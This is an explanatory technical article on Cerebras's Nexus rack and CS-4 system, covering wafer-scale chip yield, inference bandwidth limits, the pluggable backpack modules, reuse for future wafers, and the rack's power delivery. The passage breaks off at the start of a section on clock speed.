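# Cerebras's Nexus rack architecture and the three-wafer CS-4

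## Wafer-scale chips and the CS-3

Nexus is a server rack design from Cerebras Systems, a company in Sunnyvale, California, that makes processors for artificial intelligence (AI). Racks are the standard-sized cabinets that hold computers in data centers. Cerebras introduced Nexus in August 2026 with the CS-4, the first system to use it. One CS-4 fills one rack and contains three processors, each the size of a dinner plate. Cerebras promotes the system mainly for inference, which means running a finished AI model to answer requests, and its selling point is how quickly a single user receives the answer. Most of the rack's unusual features result from the processor's design.

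### Keeping the wafer whole

A wafer is a thin disc of silicon, 300 mm across in modern factories, on which a manufacturer builds circuits. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto the disc repeatedly, one field at a time, and the manufacturer then cuts the disc into separate chips, or dies. An ordinary chip can be no larger than one field, which covers at most 858 mm², according to Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026) in *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis.

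The other reason to cut a wafer into small chips is defects. Every wafer has some scattered across it, and a larger chip is more likely to contain one. If defects fall at random with density D, the chance that a chip of area A has none is e^(−DA). Cerebras' *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025) gives a density of about 0.001 defects per mm² for the 5-nanometer process of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures the wafers. At that density, a chip of 814 mm², the size of Nvidia's H100 graphics processing unit (GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI), has no defects 44 percent of the time. A chip of 46,225 mm², about 65 percent of the wafer's area, would have none about once in 10²⁰ attempts.

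Cerebras makes a chip of that size anyway and calls it the wafer-scale engine (WSE). The current design, the WSE-3, consists of 84 identical dies in a 12-by-7 grid. Wires connect neighboring dies across the strips where a saw would otherwise cut, so the whole square, 21.5 cm on a side, works as one processor. It has 970,000 very small cores, of which Cerebras enables 900,000. When a core is defective, the company shuts it off, replaces it with a spare and routes traffic around it over redundant wiring. Some of this rerouting is physical. Xie and colleagues report that each batch of wafers gets its own masks for the upper metal layers, so that the wiring avoids that batch's defective tiles. The extra masks add noticeably to the cost, but nearly every wafer is usable in a server.

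Small cores limit the area lost to each defect. In Cerebras' worked example, a WSE-3 has about 46 defects, each of which disables a 0.05 mm² core, for a total loss of about 2 mm². The 72 H100-sized chips that fit on one wafer would have 59 defects in total, each disabling a core of about 6 mm², for a loss of 361 mm². Cerebras concedes that the calculation leaves out the circuitry outside the cores, perhaps half the area, and that a cluster of defects could still ruin a wafer. The comparison also slightly overstates Cerebras' advantage, because Nvidia ships the H100 with 132 of its 144 cores active, or 92 percent, and Cerebras ships the WSE-3 with 93 percent active. The small cores therefore save hardly any silicon in the finished products, but they make a working chip of this size possible.

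Data travels short distances on the WSE because it can pass from core to core without leaving the silicon. The usual approach is to cut a wafer into dozens of GPUs and reconnect them with cables and switches, which cost money, use power and slow the data down.

A WSE-3 exchanges data with the outside world at 1.2 terabits per second, or 150 gigabytes per second (GB/s), a sixth of what Nvidia's NVLink connection gives a single Blackwell GPU. Xie and colleagues attribute this limit to the tiling. The dies join up only if every exposure is identical, so Cerebras cannot put extra connection circuits in the outermost dies alone. It would have to repeat them in all 84, and most would sit unused in the middle of the wafer, taking up room and blocking the paths between cores. The wafer is also harder to power and cool. More than 20 kilowatts go into one piece of silicon, which expands at a different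 rate from the circuit board beneath it, and across 21.5 cm the mismatch is enough to crack a conventional package. Cerebras had to develop its own cold plate, connector and assembly tools.

### Prefill, decode and the bandwidth bound

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and answer a prompt in two phases. The first, prefill, processes the prompt. The whole prompt is available from the start, so the processor can work on its tokens in parallel and use each weight (a learned number in the model) for many tokens each time it fetches it from memory. Arithmetic is therefore usually the bottleneck. The second phase, decode, generates the answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before it, so the processor has to go through the weights again for every new token. It does so little arithmetic with each weight that it spends much of its time waiting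 for data.

This puts a ceiling on the speed for any one user:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Cerebras's prospectus for its May IPO (Cerebras, 2026) uses the example of a model with 70 billion weights, which occupies 140 GB at two bytes per weight. Nvidia's B200 GPU reads its memory at about 8 terabytes per second (TB/s), so one B200 can generate at most 8,000 ÷ 140, or 57, tokens per second for one user. The WSE-3 has a memory bandwidth of 21.6 petabytes per second (PB/s), or 21,600 TB/s, so the same calculation gives a limit of about 154,000 tokens per second.

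Actual speeds can differ from both numbers. Operators can split each layer of a model across several GPUs that read their shares simultaneously, in which case the bandwidth in the formula is the GPUs' combined bandwidth. Many recent models use only part of their weights for each token, which reduces the number of bytes read. Long conversations increase it, because the processor must also read the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens. Serving many users together increases the operator's total output, since one pass through the weights produces a token for each user, but it doesn't speed up the response to any one of them.

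The wafer's bandwidth limit is so high that other factors determine its speed. In April 2026, Cerebras measured 2,457 tokens per second on Llama 3.3 70B, a model the same size as the one in the example. That is under 2 percent of the 154,000 tokens per second that bandwidth alone would allow. The 21.6 PB/s is the total across 900,000 cores, and a single user's token could use all of it only if every core read continuously for that token. In practice, a token passes through the model's layers in order and also has to travel between wafers, since 140 GB does not fit on one. Xie and colleagues describe the earlier Llama 3 70B as running on four. The bandwidth limit is therefore much more useful for explaining why GPUs are slow at decode than for predicting how fast a wafer will be.

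Because the two phases strain different parts of a machine, an operator can run them on different hardware, which is called disaggregated inference. According to Cerebras's prospectus, the wafer is the fastest option for both phases, with a much larger lead in decode. In the company's partnerships, the wafer handles decode.

### SRAM and HBM

The wafer's high bandwidth comes from its static random-access memory (SRAM), which holds each bit in a small circuit of transistors on the processor itself, beside the cores. GPUs have some SRAM too, typically hundreds of megabytes, but they keep a model's weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips next to the processor in the same package. Data from HBM crosses a comparatively narrow connection. According to Cerebras, the WSE-3 has 2,625 times the memory bandwidth of a B200.

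However, SRAM takes up far more room per bit and costs more. It covers about half the area of the WSE-3 and holds 44 GB. A single stack of current HBM holds 36 GB, and Xie and colleagues note that GPU packages now commonly have eight stacks, or 288 GB. The 140 GB model that needs four wafers would fill about half of one such package.

### The CS-3

Cerebras launched the WSE-3 in 2024 inside a system called the CS-3, which holds one wafer with its power supplies, pumps and network connections. Cerebras rates the chip at 125 petaflops, or 125 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second, on 16-bit numbers (FP16). This is a "sparse" figure, which counts multiplications by zero that the processor can skip. According to Xie and colleagues, Cerebras assumes that seven in every eight multiplications can be skipped, so the rate for ordinary, dense arithmetic is an eighth of that figure, 15.6 petaflops.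 They compare this with 35 petaflops for one of Nvidia's newer Rubin GPUs. The comparison is inexact because the Rubin figure is for 4-bit numbers, but much inference now runs at that precision. The comparison gives reason to doubt the prospectus's claims about prefill, where arithmetic matters most.

Sources disagree about the CS-3's power draw. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) puts it at 23 kW per system. A May article by Xie, Nanos and Kan for the same firm gives 25 kW for the wafer assembly alone, and a table in ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Intros Faster WSE-3 Turbo Processor and First Rack-Scale CS-4 System* (2026) lists about 27 kW for the wafer. The 23 kW figure is better supported. An earlier Cerebras product page gave it as the "peak sustained system power". Gwennap's *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture* gives the same maximum for the preceding CS-2, and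 Cerebras promised at the 2024 launch that the WSE-3 would double performance at the same power draw. Any estimate of how much more power the CS-4 uses depends on which CS-3 figure it starts from.

Xie, Shan and Chu also count two CS-3 systems per rack. Cerebras's product pages do not state a number per rack, but they give the system's height as 15 rack units on the earlier page and 16 on the current one, *CS-3 System*. A common 42-unit rack has room for two systems but not three. ServeTheHome also shows a configuration that Cerebras sold as the "CS-3 Rack" and describes it as little more than two independent systems in one cabinet.

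### What Cerebras announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, at its Supernova event, Cerebras presented the CS-4, the Nexus rack and a processor called the WSE-3 Turbo. In the press release, Cerebras (2026) claimed up to twice the speed of the CS-3, up to 30 times the speed of GPU-based systems, up to ten times the CS-3's throughput per watt, and 50 percent fewer components than in the previous system. It said the first shipments would come before the end of September. In a post the same day, Cerebras (2026) also claimed more than 1,000 tokens per second on models with over 10 trillion weights, a figure it extrapolated from internal tests. The company also described disaggregated inference, in which AMD's Helios racks or Amazon's Trainium chips would do the prefill and pass the result to the CS-4 for decode.

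A week later, on 25 August, Cerebras described the engineering at Hot Chips, a conference for processor designers, and published a summary, *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026). It covers the power converters close to the wafer, the water circuit, the shared power equipment at the front of the rack and the pluggable compute modules at the rear. According to the roadmap presented in the talk, the CS-5, due in 2027, will have a new wafer, and the CS-6 will stack additional memory on top of the wafer. ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Talks Going Rack-Scale with Their WSEs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a live report from the session, confirms that both will use Nexus.

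The specifications below are mostly Cerebras's own. The press release doesn't label the compute figures "sparse", but StorageReview's *Cerebras CS-4* does. The dense figures are one-eighth of the sparse ones, on the assumption that this ratio still holds. A CS-3 takes up half a rack and a CS-4 takes up a whole one, so the first and last columns compare systems with different footprints.

| | CS-3 (one WSE-3) | WSE-3 Turbo (one wafer) | CS-4 (three WSE-3 Turbo) |
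|---|---|---|---|
| Process | TSMC 5 nm | TSMC 5 nm | TSMC 5 nm |
| Silicon area | 46,225 mm² | 46,225 mm² | 138,675 mm² |
| Transistors | 4 trillion | 4 trillion | 12 trillion |
| Active cores | 900,000 | 900,000 | 2.7 million |
| SRAM | 44 GB | 44 GB | 132 GB |
| Compute, sparse FP16 | 125 petaflops | 250 petaflops | 750 petaflops |
| Compute, dense FP16 | 15.6 petaflops | 31.3 petaflops | 93.8 petaflops |
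| Memory bandwidth | 21.6 PB/s | 43.2 PB/s | 129.6 PB/s |
| On-wafer fabric bandwidth | 26.7 PB/s | 53.5 PB/s | 160.5 PB/s |
| Off-wafer bandwidth | 1.2 Tbit/s | 2.4 Tbit/s | 7.2 Tbit/s |
| Off-wafer latency | 5 µs | as low as 2 µs | as low as 2 µs |
| Power | about 23 kW | 42–45 kW (a third of the rack) | 125–135 kW (Xie, Shan and Chu) |

The WSE-3 Turbo has the same area, transistors, cores, memory and manufacturing process as the 2024 WSE-3, although Cerebras's press release introduces it under the heading "A New Processor". Xie, Shan and Chu, like ServeTheHome, describe the Turbo as a WSE-3 that runs at twice the clock speed, which the CS-4 makes possible by supplying far more power to each wafer. The rates in the table support this description, since compute and all three bandwidths almost exactly double.

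A newer process would have given Cerebras little more memory. Its first wafer, made at 16 nanometers, held 18 GB of SRAM. The second, made at 7 nanometers, held 40 GB, but the WSE-3 holds only 44 GB. According to the May SemiAnalysis article, SRAM cells have practically stopped shrinking, and the most common 3-nanometer process stores no more per square millimeter than the 5-nanometer one. Adding SRAM would therefore leave less area for cores. For the CS-4, Cerebras raised the wafer's speed and kept its capacity at 44 GB.

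## The Nexus rack and its pluggable backpacks

Cerebras describes Nexus as a "reusable rack-scale platform". The rack has power equipment at the front and room for three wafers at the rear, each in a removable module that the company calls a backpack. The CS-4 is a Nexus rack with three WSE-3 Turbos, and a later product could put a different processor in the same kind of rack.

Each CS-3 was a self-contained box with two pumps, 12 power supplies and its own equipment for passing heat to the air or to the building's water, so a rack with two CS-3s held two sets of all these parts. Nexus moves the power supplies to the front of the rack and the pumps and heat exchangers outside it. The wafer and the parts closest to it form the backpack, which ServeTheHome identifies as the successor to the "engine block" at the core of every earlier Cerebras system.

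### The front and rear of the rack

Up to six electrical feeds enter at the top of the rack. Conductors built into the frame carry the current down both sides to circuit breakers and power supplies, which convert it from alternating to direct current. The three backpacks share the incoming feeds and the distribution, but each has its own group of up to 30 power supplies, although Cerebras calls all of this infrastructure shared. The power supplies are air-cooled, so the front also contains fans, and only the rear of the rack depends on water.

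The three backpacks are stacked at the rear of the rack. Two water manifolds, pipes that connect one line to several branches, run along the sides of the rack, one for supply and one for return. Optical network fibers run through protected conduits, out of the way of a technician pulling out a backpack. This layout also keeps the water away from the high-voltage equipment.

Some of what the wafers need is outside the rack. Xie, Shan and Chu explain that Cerebras could remove the pumps and heat exchangers because new data centers supply cooling liquid to whole racks. ServeTheHome notes that the rack has no major networking equipment outside the backpacks, which connect either directly to one another or to switches elsewhere. According to Xie and colleagues, each CS-3 also came with a separate server with 6 TB of ordinary memory for the parts of the KV cache that did not fit on the wafer. Cerebras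 has not said in its CS-4 posts whether the new system needs such a server or where it would go. A count of racks therefore understates the floor space and power a working installation needs.

### Inside a backpack

The wafer stands upright in the backpack, parallel to the front and back of the rack. According to Xie, Shan and Chu, the power modules attach to the face toward the front, where the power supplies are, and the cooling reaches the wafer from the rear. Because both faces are occupied, data has to leave at the edges. One Wafer I/O Module attaches to the top edge and another to the bottom, and together with the square wafer they form an upright rectangle.

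StorageReview's exploded view shows the same main parts: a cold plate (a metal plate with water running through it), the wafer, the I/O boards and the power assembly. The backpack also contains control electronics, which StorageReview places directly behind the wafer.

Each backpack regulates its own water. A meter records the water's flow and its temperature at the inlet and outlet, and an actuator adjusts how much reaches the cold plates. Sensors detect leaks and condensation.

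Parts of this design predate Nexus. The CS-3's engine block was a stack of cold plate, wafer, flexible connector and circuit board, with power arriving on one side and heat leaving on the other. It plugged into its power supplies through blind-mate connectors, which engage without cables when two assemblies slide together. For Nexus, Cerebras changed what the removable unit includes. A backpack contains the network interface and water controls as well as the wafer, and it plugs into a rack that serves three backpacks.

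### Installing and replacing a backpack

Installation starts at the front, where data center staff put the power rack in place and electricians wire the feeds into the top. The rack needs no further internal power cabling because its conductors are built in. Technicians then plug the backpacks into the rear on site. Cerebras claims that this shortens deployment from days to hours. This order also lets a site finish its wiring, plumbing and fiber before any wafers arrive.

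Replacing a backpack reverses the last step. The water connections are dry quick-disconnects, with valves that close as they separate, so a technician can remove a backpack without draining the system. The manifolds and fiber conduits stay in place. Cerebras says a backpack can be replaced "without disturbing the rack's shared water or network infrastructure".

That statement leaves open whether the other two wafers keep running during the work. The hardware suggests they could, since each backpack has its own power supplies and valves, and when its sensors detect a leak, the system automatically cuts power to those supplies. But Cerebras's claim covers only water and networking, and the company has not said that technicians may unplug a backpack while the rest of the rack is live.

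The network could also be an obstacle. In one of the two arrangements that ServeTheHome describes, direct links join the backpacks in a chain, and removing one from the middle would break the chain. Xie, Shan and Chu infer that the I/O modules can pass data along different routes through the wafers, but Cerebras has not described how the modules would route around a missing backpack.

Taking one wafer offline can interrupt an entire model, because a large model occupies many wafers. Chieng (2026), in *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras*, uses the example of Kimi K3, an open model with about 3 trillion weights. At four bits per weight, it takes up 1.5 TB. With 44 GB per wafer, it needs at least 35 wafers, or 12 racks, before any allowance for the KV cache. Cerebras uses pipeline parallelism, in which successive wafers hold successive layers, so every token has to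 pass through all 35. If one wafer goes offline, that copy of the model cannot produce another token until a different wafer holds the missing layers.

In principle a spare wafer could take over quickly. At the WSE-3 Turbo's full off-wafer rate of 300 GB/s, refilling 44 GB of memory takes about 0.15 seconds. The KV cache is harder to recover because SRAM loses its contents without power. Unless a copy exists elsewhere, the system has to recompute the lost part for every conversation in progress. Xie, Shan and Chu report that Cerebras is investing in error recovery and in redundancy at the wafer-tray level. The company has not published how many spares it keeps or how long a recovery takes.

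Without spares, replacement time matters greatly. Suppose, for illustration, that each wafer fails once a year and that failures are independent. If a replacement takes two days, all 35 wafers work at the same time for (1 − 48/8,760)³⁵, or about 83 percent, of the year. If it takes four hours, the figure rises to about 98 percent.

Futurum's *Cerebras CS-4 Makes the Rack the New Chip* (2026), an analyst's assessment of the launch, objects that the doubled power puts thermal stress on "exactly the component that cannot be swapped when it fails". This is probably true of the bare wafer, which takes special tools to assemble. Cerebras addresses the problem with the backpack, which lets a technician exchange the whole assembly and send the faulty one away for repair. But the replaceable unit is large. Removing one backpack takes out a third of the rack's processors, while removing a four-GPU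 tray from an Nvidia NVL72 rack takes out one-eighteenth of its 72 GPUs.

Operators of GPU racks also have detailed instructions for this work. Lenovo's *Hardware replacement procedures*, for example, covers how to remove and install every serviceable component in one of its rack systems, and reserves jobs such as replacing a compute tray for trained technicians. Cerebras's public descriptions of the CS-4 contain nothing comparable, and omit the backpack's weight, the lifting equipment it requires and the tests a technician must run before returning a rack to service.

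### What a new wafer could reuse

Cerebras argues that a modular rack lets it ship an improved part before it has redesigned the others. "Reusable" could mean that Cerebras builds new racks to the same design, which would save engineering work and let its factories keep their tooling. It could also mean that a customer keeps an installed rack and changes only the backpacks, which would also save equipment and construction.

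Reports of the launch support the second meaning. ServeTheHome writes that Cerebras and its customers are meant to reuse racks by swapping wafers, and Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports the company's claim that future wafers built for this architecture can be installed without replacing the entire rack. Nobody can test the claim yet, since only one generation of backpack exists.

Cerebras has not published a list of compatible parts, but the rack's layout and the CS-3's construction give some idea of which parts an operator could keep when moving to a new wafer.

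| Part | With a new wafer | Main condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Frame, manifolds and fiber conduits | Reusable | The new backpack must have the same dimensions and connectors, and the pipes must carry enough water |
| Electrical feeds, breakers and power supplies | Reusable | The new backpack must accept the same voltage and stay within the supplies' capacity |
| Wafer I/O Modules | Possibly reusable | The connections at the wafer's edge must match |
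| Power converters beside the wafer | Probably new | They have to match the wafer's layout, voltage and current |
| Cold plate and wafer connector | Probably new | They have to match the wafer's heat output and thermal expansion |
| Wafer | New | |

Some parts, such as the converters, depend closely on the wafer. According to Xie and colleagues, the CS-3 has 12 power boards with seven converters each, and each converter lines up with one of the wafer's 84 dies. A wafer with larger or smaller dies would need a different power assembly. Since the converters are inside the backpack, Cerebras can change them without altering the front of the rack, as long as the new ones accept the same input.

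The parts an operator could keep are probably the cheaper ones. Xie and colleagues estimate that the components in a CS-3 and its memory server cost $450,000, including only about $20,000 for the silicon wafer. Other major expenses are the custom chip masks, the power converters, the cooling assembly and Cerebras's in-house assembly work. In a Nexus rack, nearly all of these costs belong to the backpack. An operator who upgrades would therefore buy most of the expensive hardware again and save mainly on the power supplies and the electrical and plumbing work at the site.

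Cerebras itself could be one of the main beneficiaries. Cloud and other services made up about 67 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to *发布利好，英伟达竞争对手，盘后暴涨超18%* (2026), an earnings report in the Chinese newspaper Securities Times (证券时报). A company that runs its own machines can plan upgrades across a whole data center without having to persuade a customer.

The strongest evidence of modularity so far is the I/O module, which Xie, Shan and Chu say can be upgraded in the field so that Cerebras can adopt new networking standards without redesigning the chassis. They suspect that Cerebras had Amazon in mind, since Amazon would want to use its own network cards to connect the CS-4 to Trainium servers. ServeTheHome also expects Cerebras to reprogram or swap the modules to suit a partner's equipment. Such changes would not alter the wafer, power supplies or cooling.

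Compute, power and cooling are harder to separate. Cerebras promises in its launch post that innovation in one part of Nexus will not have to wait for the rest, but it opens the post by saying that compute, power, cooling and I/O "have to move forward together". The CS-4 partly supports both statements. ServeTheHome notes that keeping the existing wafer allowed Cerebras to develop the rack separately from the processor. Yet the doubled clock speed depended on the new rack's power and cooling.

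The two ideas are compatible if the rack has spare capacity. Cerebras can then introduce a new wafer without changing the rest of the rack, as long as the wafer stays within limits the company set when it designed Nexus. Cerebras has not published those limits, but some of its specifications give a rough idea of them.

Power is the clearest case. Each CS-4 wafer accounts for roughly 42 to 45 kW of the rack's total power and has up to 30 power supplies. Cerebras has not given their output, but the CS-3's supplies provided 3.3 kW each. If the CS-4's match that, 30 of them would deliver 99 kW, or 66 kW if the operator held a third in reserve. Nexus would then have room for a wafer that needs considerably more power, though perhaps not for one that needs twice as much with full redundancy.

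The building also limits which racks can be installed. Futurum gives 120 to 140 kW as the reported power of a CS-4 rack, about half of what it expects for AMD's Helios and Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, so new data centers will have to accommodate racks much more demanding than the CS-4. An older site that sized its power feeds and water supply for the CS-4 might still need construction work before it could install a successor that draws more power, even if the rack itself could stay.

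Physical size should cause less trouble. Tom's Hardware expects chip factories to keep using 300 mm wafers for the foreseeable future, so Cerebras's next processor is unlikely to outgrow the backpack. The limit of three positions matters more, because any further gain in performance per rack must come from the individual wafers. Cerebras intends to double token generation speed every year for several years. It achieved the latest doubling largely by doubling the power, which it could not do many more times within one rack design.

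### CS-5 and CS-6

The first test of reuse will be the CS-5 in 2027. Cerebras says it designed Nexus and the CS-5's new wafer together, so the rack's power, cooling and connectors should suit that wafer. Securities Times reported on 13 November 2026 that another Cerebras system had entered testing, but did not give the model number, so it may not be the CS-5.

Cerebras has set these targets for the CS-5:

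- up to 10,000 tokens per second per user on smaller open models, including Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b
- up to 5,000 tokens per second per user on the largest models, with Kimi and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as examples
- 3 million tokens per second per megawatt on those largest models
- support for models with more than 50 trillion weights at interactive speeds

Cerebras cites more than 4,400 tokens per second per user for gpt-oss-120b on the CS-4, so the first target is about 2.3 times as fast. For models with several trillion weights, Chieng gives a range of 1,000 to more than 2,000 tokens per second on the present wafer, so the second target of 5,000 would be roughly 2.5 to 5 times as fast. If the CS-5 met the second and third targets together, one megawatt would serve 600 users at full speed. Cerebras has not made clear whether it expects to reach both in the same configuration.

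The last target adds little to what Cerebras already claims for the CS-4. On the product page, *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster*, the company promises more than 1,000 tokens per second on models with over 50 trillion weights. The August launch post had given the threshold as 10 trillion.

Cerebras has not announced the new wafer's manufacturing process, power draw or memory capacity. A newer process would add little SRAM, so the CS-5 could be much faster than the CS-4 and still need nearly as many racks to hold a large model.

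Cerebras proposes to solve that problem with the CS-6, which it began working on in 2024. It plans to stack dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the type used in HBM, on the wafer. The wafer would keep some SRAM beside its cores and reach the DRAM through very many short vertical connections. Cerebras has set no speed target for the system, but it promises an "order-of-magnitude smaller system footprint", which would reduce the minimum for Kimi K3 from 35 wafers to about four. If capacity alone determined the number of wafers, each of them would need around 400 GB of memory.

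Journalists have interpreted the smaller footprint differently from Cerebras. Tom's Hardware takes it to mean a smaller chip, which might allow Cerebras to produce more processors from a limited supply of wafers. ServeTheHome, reporting live from the Hot Chips talk, also mentions smaller processors and suggests that Cerebras would give up some SRAM to make room for more computing hardware. In its own post, Cerebras attributes the saving to fitting more of a model on each system, which would reduce the number of systems needed. The difference affects Nexus because a processor of another size would require a redesigned backpack, while a full wafer with memory on top might fit the present one.

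Stacking creates a problem for the backpack in either case. Power currently enters one face of the wafer and heat leaves through the other, and a layer of DRAM has to lie on one of those faces. Either the processor's current or its heat then has to pass through or around the DRAM, depending on which face it covers. DRAM also retains data less reliably at high temperatures. Xie and colleagues doubt the concept's timeline and feasibility because heating causes mechanical stress and two whole wafers are difficult to bond. Manufacturers routinely bond wafers, but they do not normally use the result as a single chip.

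It is also less certain that the CS-6 will use Nexus. ServeTheHome's account of the August launch says Cerebras has already committed to the platform for both the CS-5 and the CS-6. Cerebras's written summary of the Hot Chips talk says Nexus will support multiple generations, but it names only the CS-5's wafer as designed together with the rack, and its description of the CS-6 does not mention Nexus.

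## Power delivery, cooling and the doubled clock speed

The WSE-3 Turbo's clock runs at about 2.8 gigahertz, up from 1.4 in the WSE-3, according to Gear Live's *Cerebras Built a Chip the Size of a Dinner Plate* (2026). A faster clock makes a chip use more power and give off more heat, so the CS-4's speed depends on how much power the rack can deliver to each wafer and how much heat it can remove.

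Cerebras has not published the rack's power draw. Xie, Shan and Chu estimate 125 to 135 kW and Futurum estimates 120 to 140 kW, but the two estimates may not be independent, since Futurum does not name its source. A rack with two CS-3s draws about 46 kW. On launch day, ServeTheHome estimated about 54 kW per wafer, or 162 kW for three, by doubling its figure for the CS-3's wafer, which was probably too high to begin with. Xie, Shan and Chu's estimate works out to 42 to 45 kW per wafer, but each wafer receives less than that because the rack also powers fans and network modules and loses some electricity in conversion.

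### The path of the electricity

The power supplies at the front of the rack deliver direct current (DC) at 54.5 volts. Converters inside the backpack then lower the voltage to the one volt or less that the transistors need.

Each supply accepts alternating current (AC) at up to 277 V, the voltage between one phase and neutral in a North American 480 V three-phase system (480 ÷ √3). A three-phase system carries power on three wires whose voltages peak in turn, and it works best when all three carry the same load. Cerebras describes the CS-4's power distribution as fully phase balanced.

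Each power supply has its own 30-amp circuit breaker, so a fault in one of a backpack's 30 supplies need not disconnect the other 29. The breaker also limits the size of each supply. At 277 V, 30 amps is 8.3 kW, and US electrical practice normally limits a continuous load to 80 percent of the breaker's rating, or 6.6 kW. The CS-3's 3.3 kW supplies would draw only about 12 amps at that voltage, so the breakers could handle considerably larger ones.

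The rack also has to keep running when one of its incoming feeds fails. Cerebras supports four arrangements: 5+1, 4+1, 3+1 and 4+2. The first number is how many feeds can carry the full load, and the second is how many can fail. All the feeds run at once and share the load of each backpack. In a 5+1 rack that draws 135 kW, each feed normally carries a sixth of the power, or 22.5 kW. If one fails, each of the remaining five carries a fifth, or 27 kW.

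| Scheme | Feeds | Normal load per feed | Load per feed after the permitted failures | Total feed capacity needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5+1 | 6 | 22.5 kW | 27 kW | 162 kW |
| 4+1 | 5 | 27 kW | 33.8 kW | 169 kW |
| 3+1 | 4 | 33.8 kW | 45 kW | 180 kW |
| 4+2 | 6 | 22.5 kW | 33.8 kW | 203 kW |

An operator who wants fewer feeds needs larger ones and must pay for more spare capacity. The 4+2 arrangement sets aside the most capacity, but it lets an electrician work on one feed while the rack stays protected against losing another. If the power supplies are spread evenly over the six feeds, losing two feeds leaves a backpack with 20 of its 30 supplies. Each would then have to provide 2.25 kW for a 45 kW wafer, which even the CS-3's supplies could deliver.

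The last conversion, beside the wafer, is DC-to-DC. According to Cerebras, the power supplies at the front already deliver 54.5 V DC, and the high-voltage AC equipment is kept there, away from the water, so the converters beside the wafer have no alternating current to convert. StorageReview describes DC-to-DC voltage regulation beside the wafer, and ServeTheHome, reporting on the slides during the talk, also refers to DC-to-DC converters. However, Cerebras's Hot Chips post calls these parts "AC/DC converters", and Gear Live repeats the term.

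The CS-3 worked similarly. According to Xie and colleagues, its power supplies delivered 50 V, which the next stages reduced to 12 V and then to 1 V. Cerebras has not disclosed whether the CS-4 keeps an intermediate voltage. In the newsletter post *Cerebras Supernova 2026*, Irrational Analysis (2026), an investor in semiconductor companies, guesses that the front of the rack does most of the conversion and that the wafer module contains only a final "current multiplier". Such a converter divides the voltage by a fixed ratio and multiplies the current by nearly the same ratio. The guess predates the Hot Chips talk and fits the 54.5 V figure only in part. The front converts AC to DC, but nearly all of the reduction from 54.5 V to the wafer's voltage has to happen in the backpack.

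### Why half a millimeter matters

Power is voltage times current, so a processor that runs at a low voltage needs a very large current. Cerebras has not published the WSE-3 Turbo's voltage. In *Cerebras CS-3 wafer-scale million-core AI chip* (2025), a video interview, chief architect Michael James discusses a current of around 30,000 amperes at roughly 25 kW for the CS-3. Those figures imply about 0.83 V, a little below the 1 V that Xie and colleagues give.

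If the WSE-3 Turbo runs at 0.8 V, an assumption based on the CS-3, a wafer that draws 42 to 45 kW would need 52,500 to 56,250 amperes. At 54.5 V, 45 kW takes 826 amperes.

The difference is important because every conductor has some resistance, R, and turns part of the power into heat:

power lost = I²R

where I is the current. Losing 1 kW of the 45 kW on the way would take a resistance of about 1.5 milliohms at 54.5 V. At 0.8 V, it would take only 0.32 microohms, roughly 4,600 times less. Engineers therefore try to carry the power at the higher voltage for as long as possible and convert it at the last moment.

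Cerebras says that the converters on a conventional GPU board are about 50 mm from the processor, and that the current reaches it through layers of copper in the board. In the CS-4, the distance is about 0.5 mm, and the final part of the path does not pass through a circuit board. Resistance is proportional to length, so a path 100 times shorter has a hundredth of the resistance if the copper is equally thick.

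The direction of the current also matters for a wafer. If 56,250 amperes flow perpendicular to the wafer through 0.5 mm of copper covering a tenth of its area, the loss is roughly 6 watts. If the same current comes in from all four sides through 50 mm of circuit board with a total copper thickness of 1 mm, the loss is roughly 3 kW. The return path doubles both losses, and connectors add more. Coming in from the sides would also bring the power only to the wafer's edge, nearly 11 cm from its center. The trade publication Semiconductor Engineering describes how Cerebras had to deliver current perpendicular to the silicon.

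However, Cerebras had already done this in the CS-3, where the converters were on one side of a circuit board and the wafer was on the other, so the current passed straight through. Futurum describes Cerebras as moving from 50 mm to 0.5 mm, but the 50 mm figure is for GPU boards. Cerebras has not published the distance for the CS-3, and the improvement over it is probably much smaller than a factor of 100.

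A better estimate of that improvement comes from Cerebras's statement that the CS-4 delivers nearly twice as much power at almost the same voltage with little additional resistive loss. Twice the power at the same voltage means twice the current, which would quadruple the loss if the resistance stayed the same. To keep the loss about constant, Cerebras must have cut the resistance by roughly three quarters. Removing the circuit board could plausibly account for much of this reduction, although the company has not published measurements.

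Without such a change, resistive losses grow much faster than power. *Driving Power Delivery Innovations for the AI Data Center Era* (Radhakrishnan, Javvaji and Butzen, 2026), a white paper from Intel's chip-manufacturing business, compares a 1 kW GPU with a 5 kW one. Resistance wastes 89 watts in the smaller GPU's supply and 2,222 watts in the larger one's, 25 times as much for five times the power. Intel sells technology for moving converters closer to processors, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the factor of 25 follows directly from I²R.

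When many circuits start working at once, the current rises faster than the supply can respond, and the voltage at the transistors briefly falls. This is called voltage droop. To prevent errors, engineers set the normal voltage higher than the chip would otherwise need, which wastes power the rest of the time. Radhakrishnan and colleagues put this waste at 174 watts for the 1 kW GPU and 1,528 watts for the 5 kW one. A converter near the processor can respond faster, so engineers can add less extra voltage.

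Cerebras also limits sudden changes in current. James explains that when a workload stops, the CS-3's control logic runs dummy operations so that the power changes gradually instead of producing a destructive current spike. The WSE-3 Turbo has the same underlying design, so it presumably does this too. The need would be greater, since its current can change by about twice as much.

GPU makers are also shortening the power path. Electronic Design's *Integrated Voltage Regulators Help Pull Heat Out of Processors* (2026) reports that AI chips are starting to receive power from converters directly beneath them. Cerebras's comparison with a 50 mm path therefore applies to conventional boards, and its advantage will shrink as this design spreads.

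### From more power to a faster clock

The power that a chip uses for switching is approximately

P ≈ CV²f

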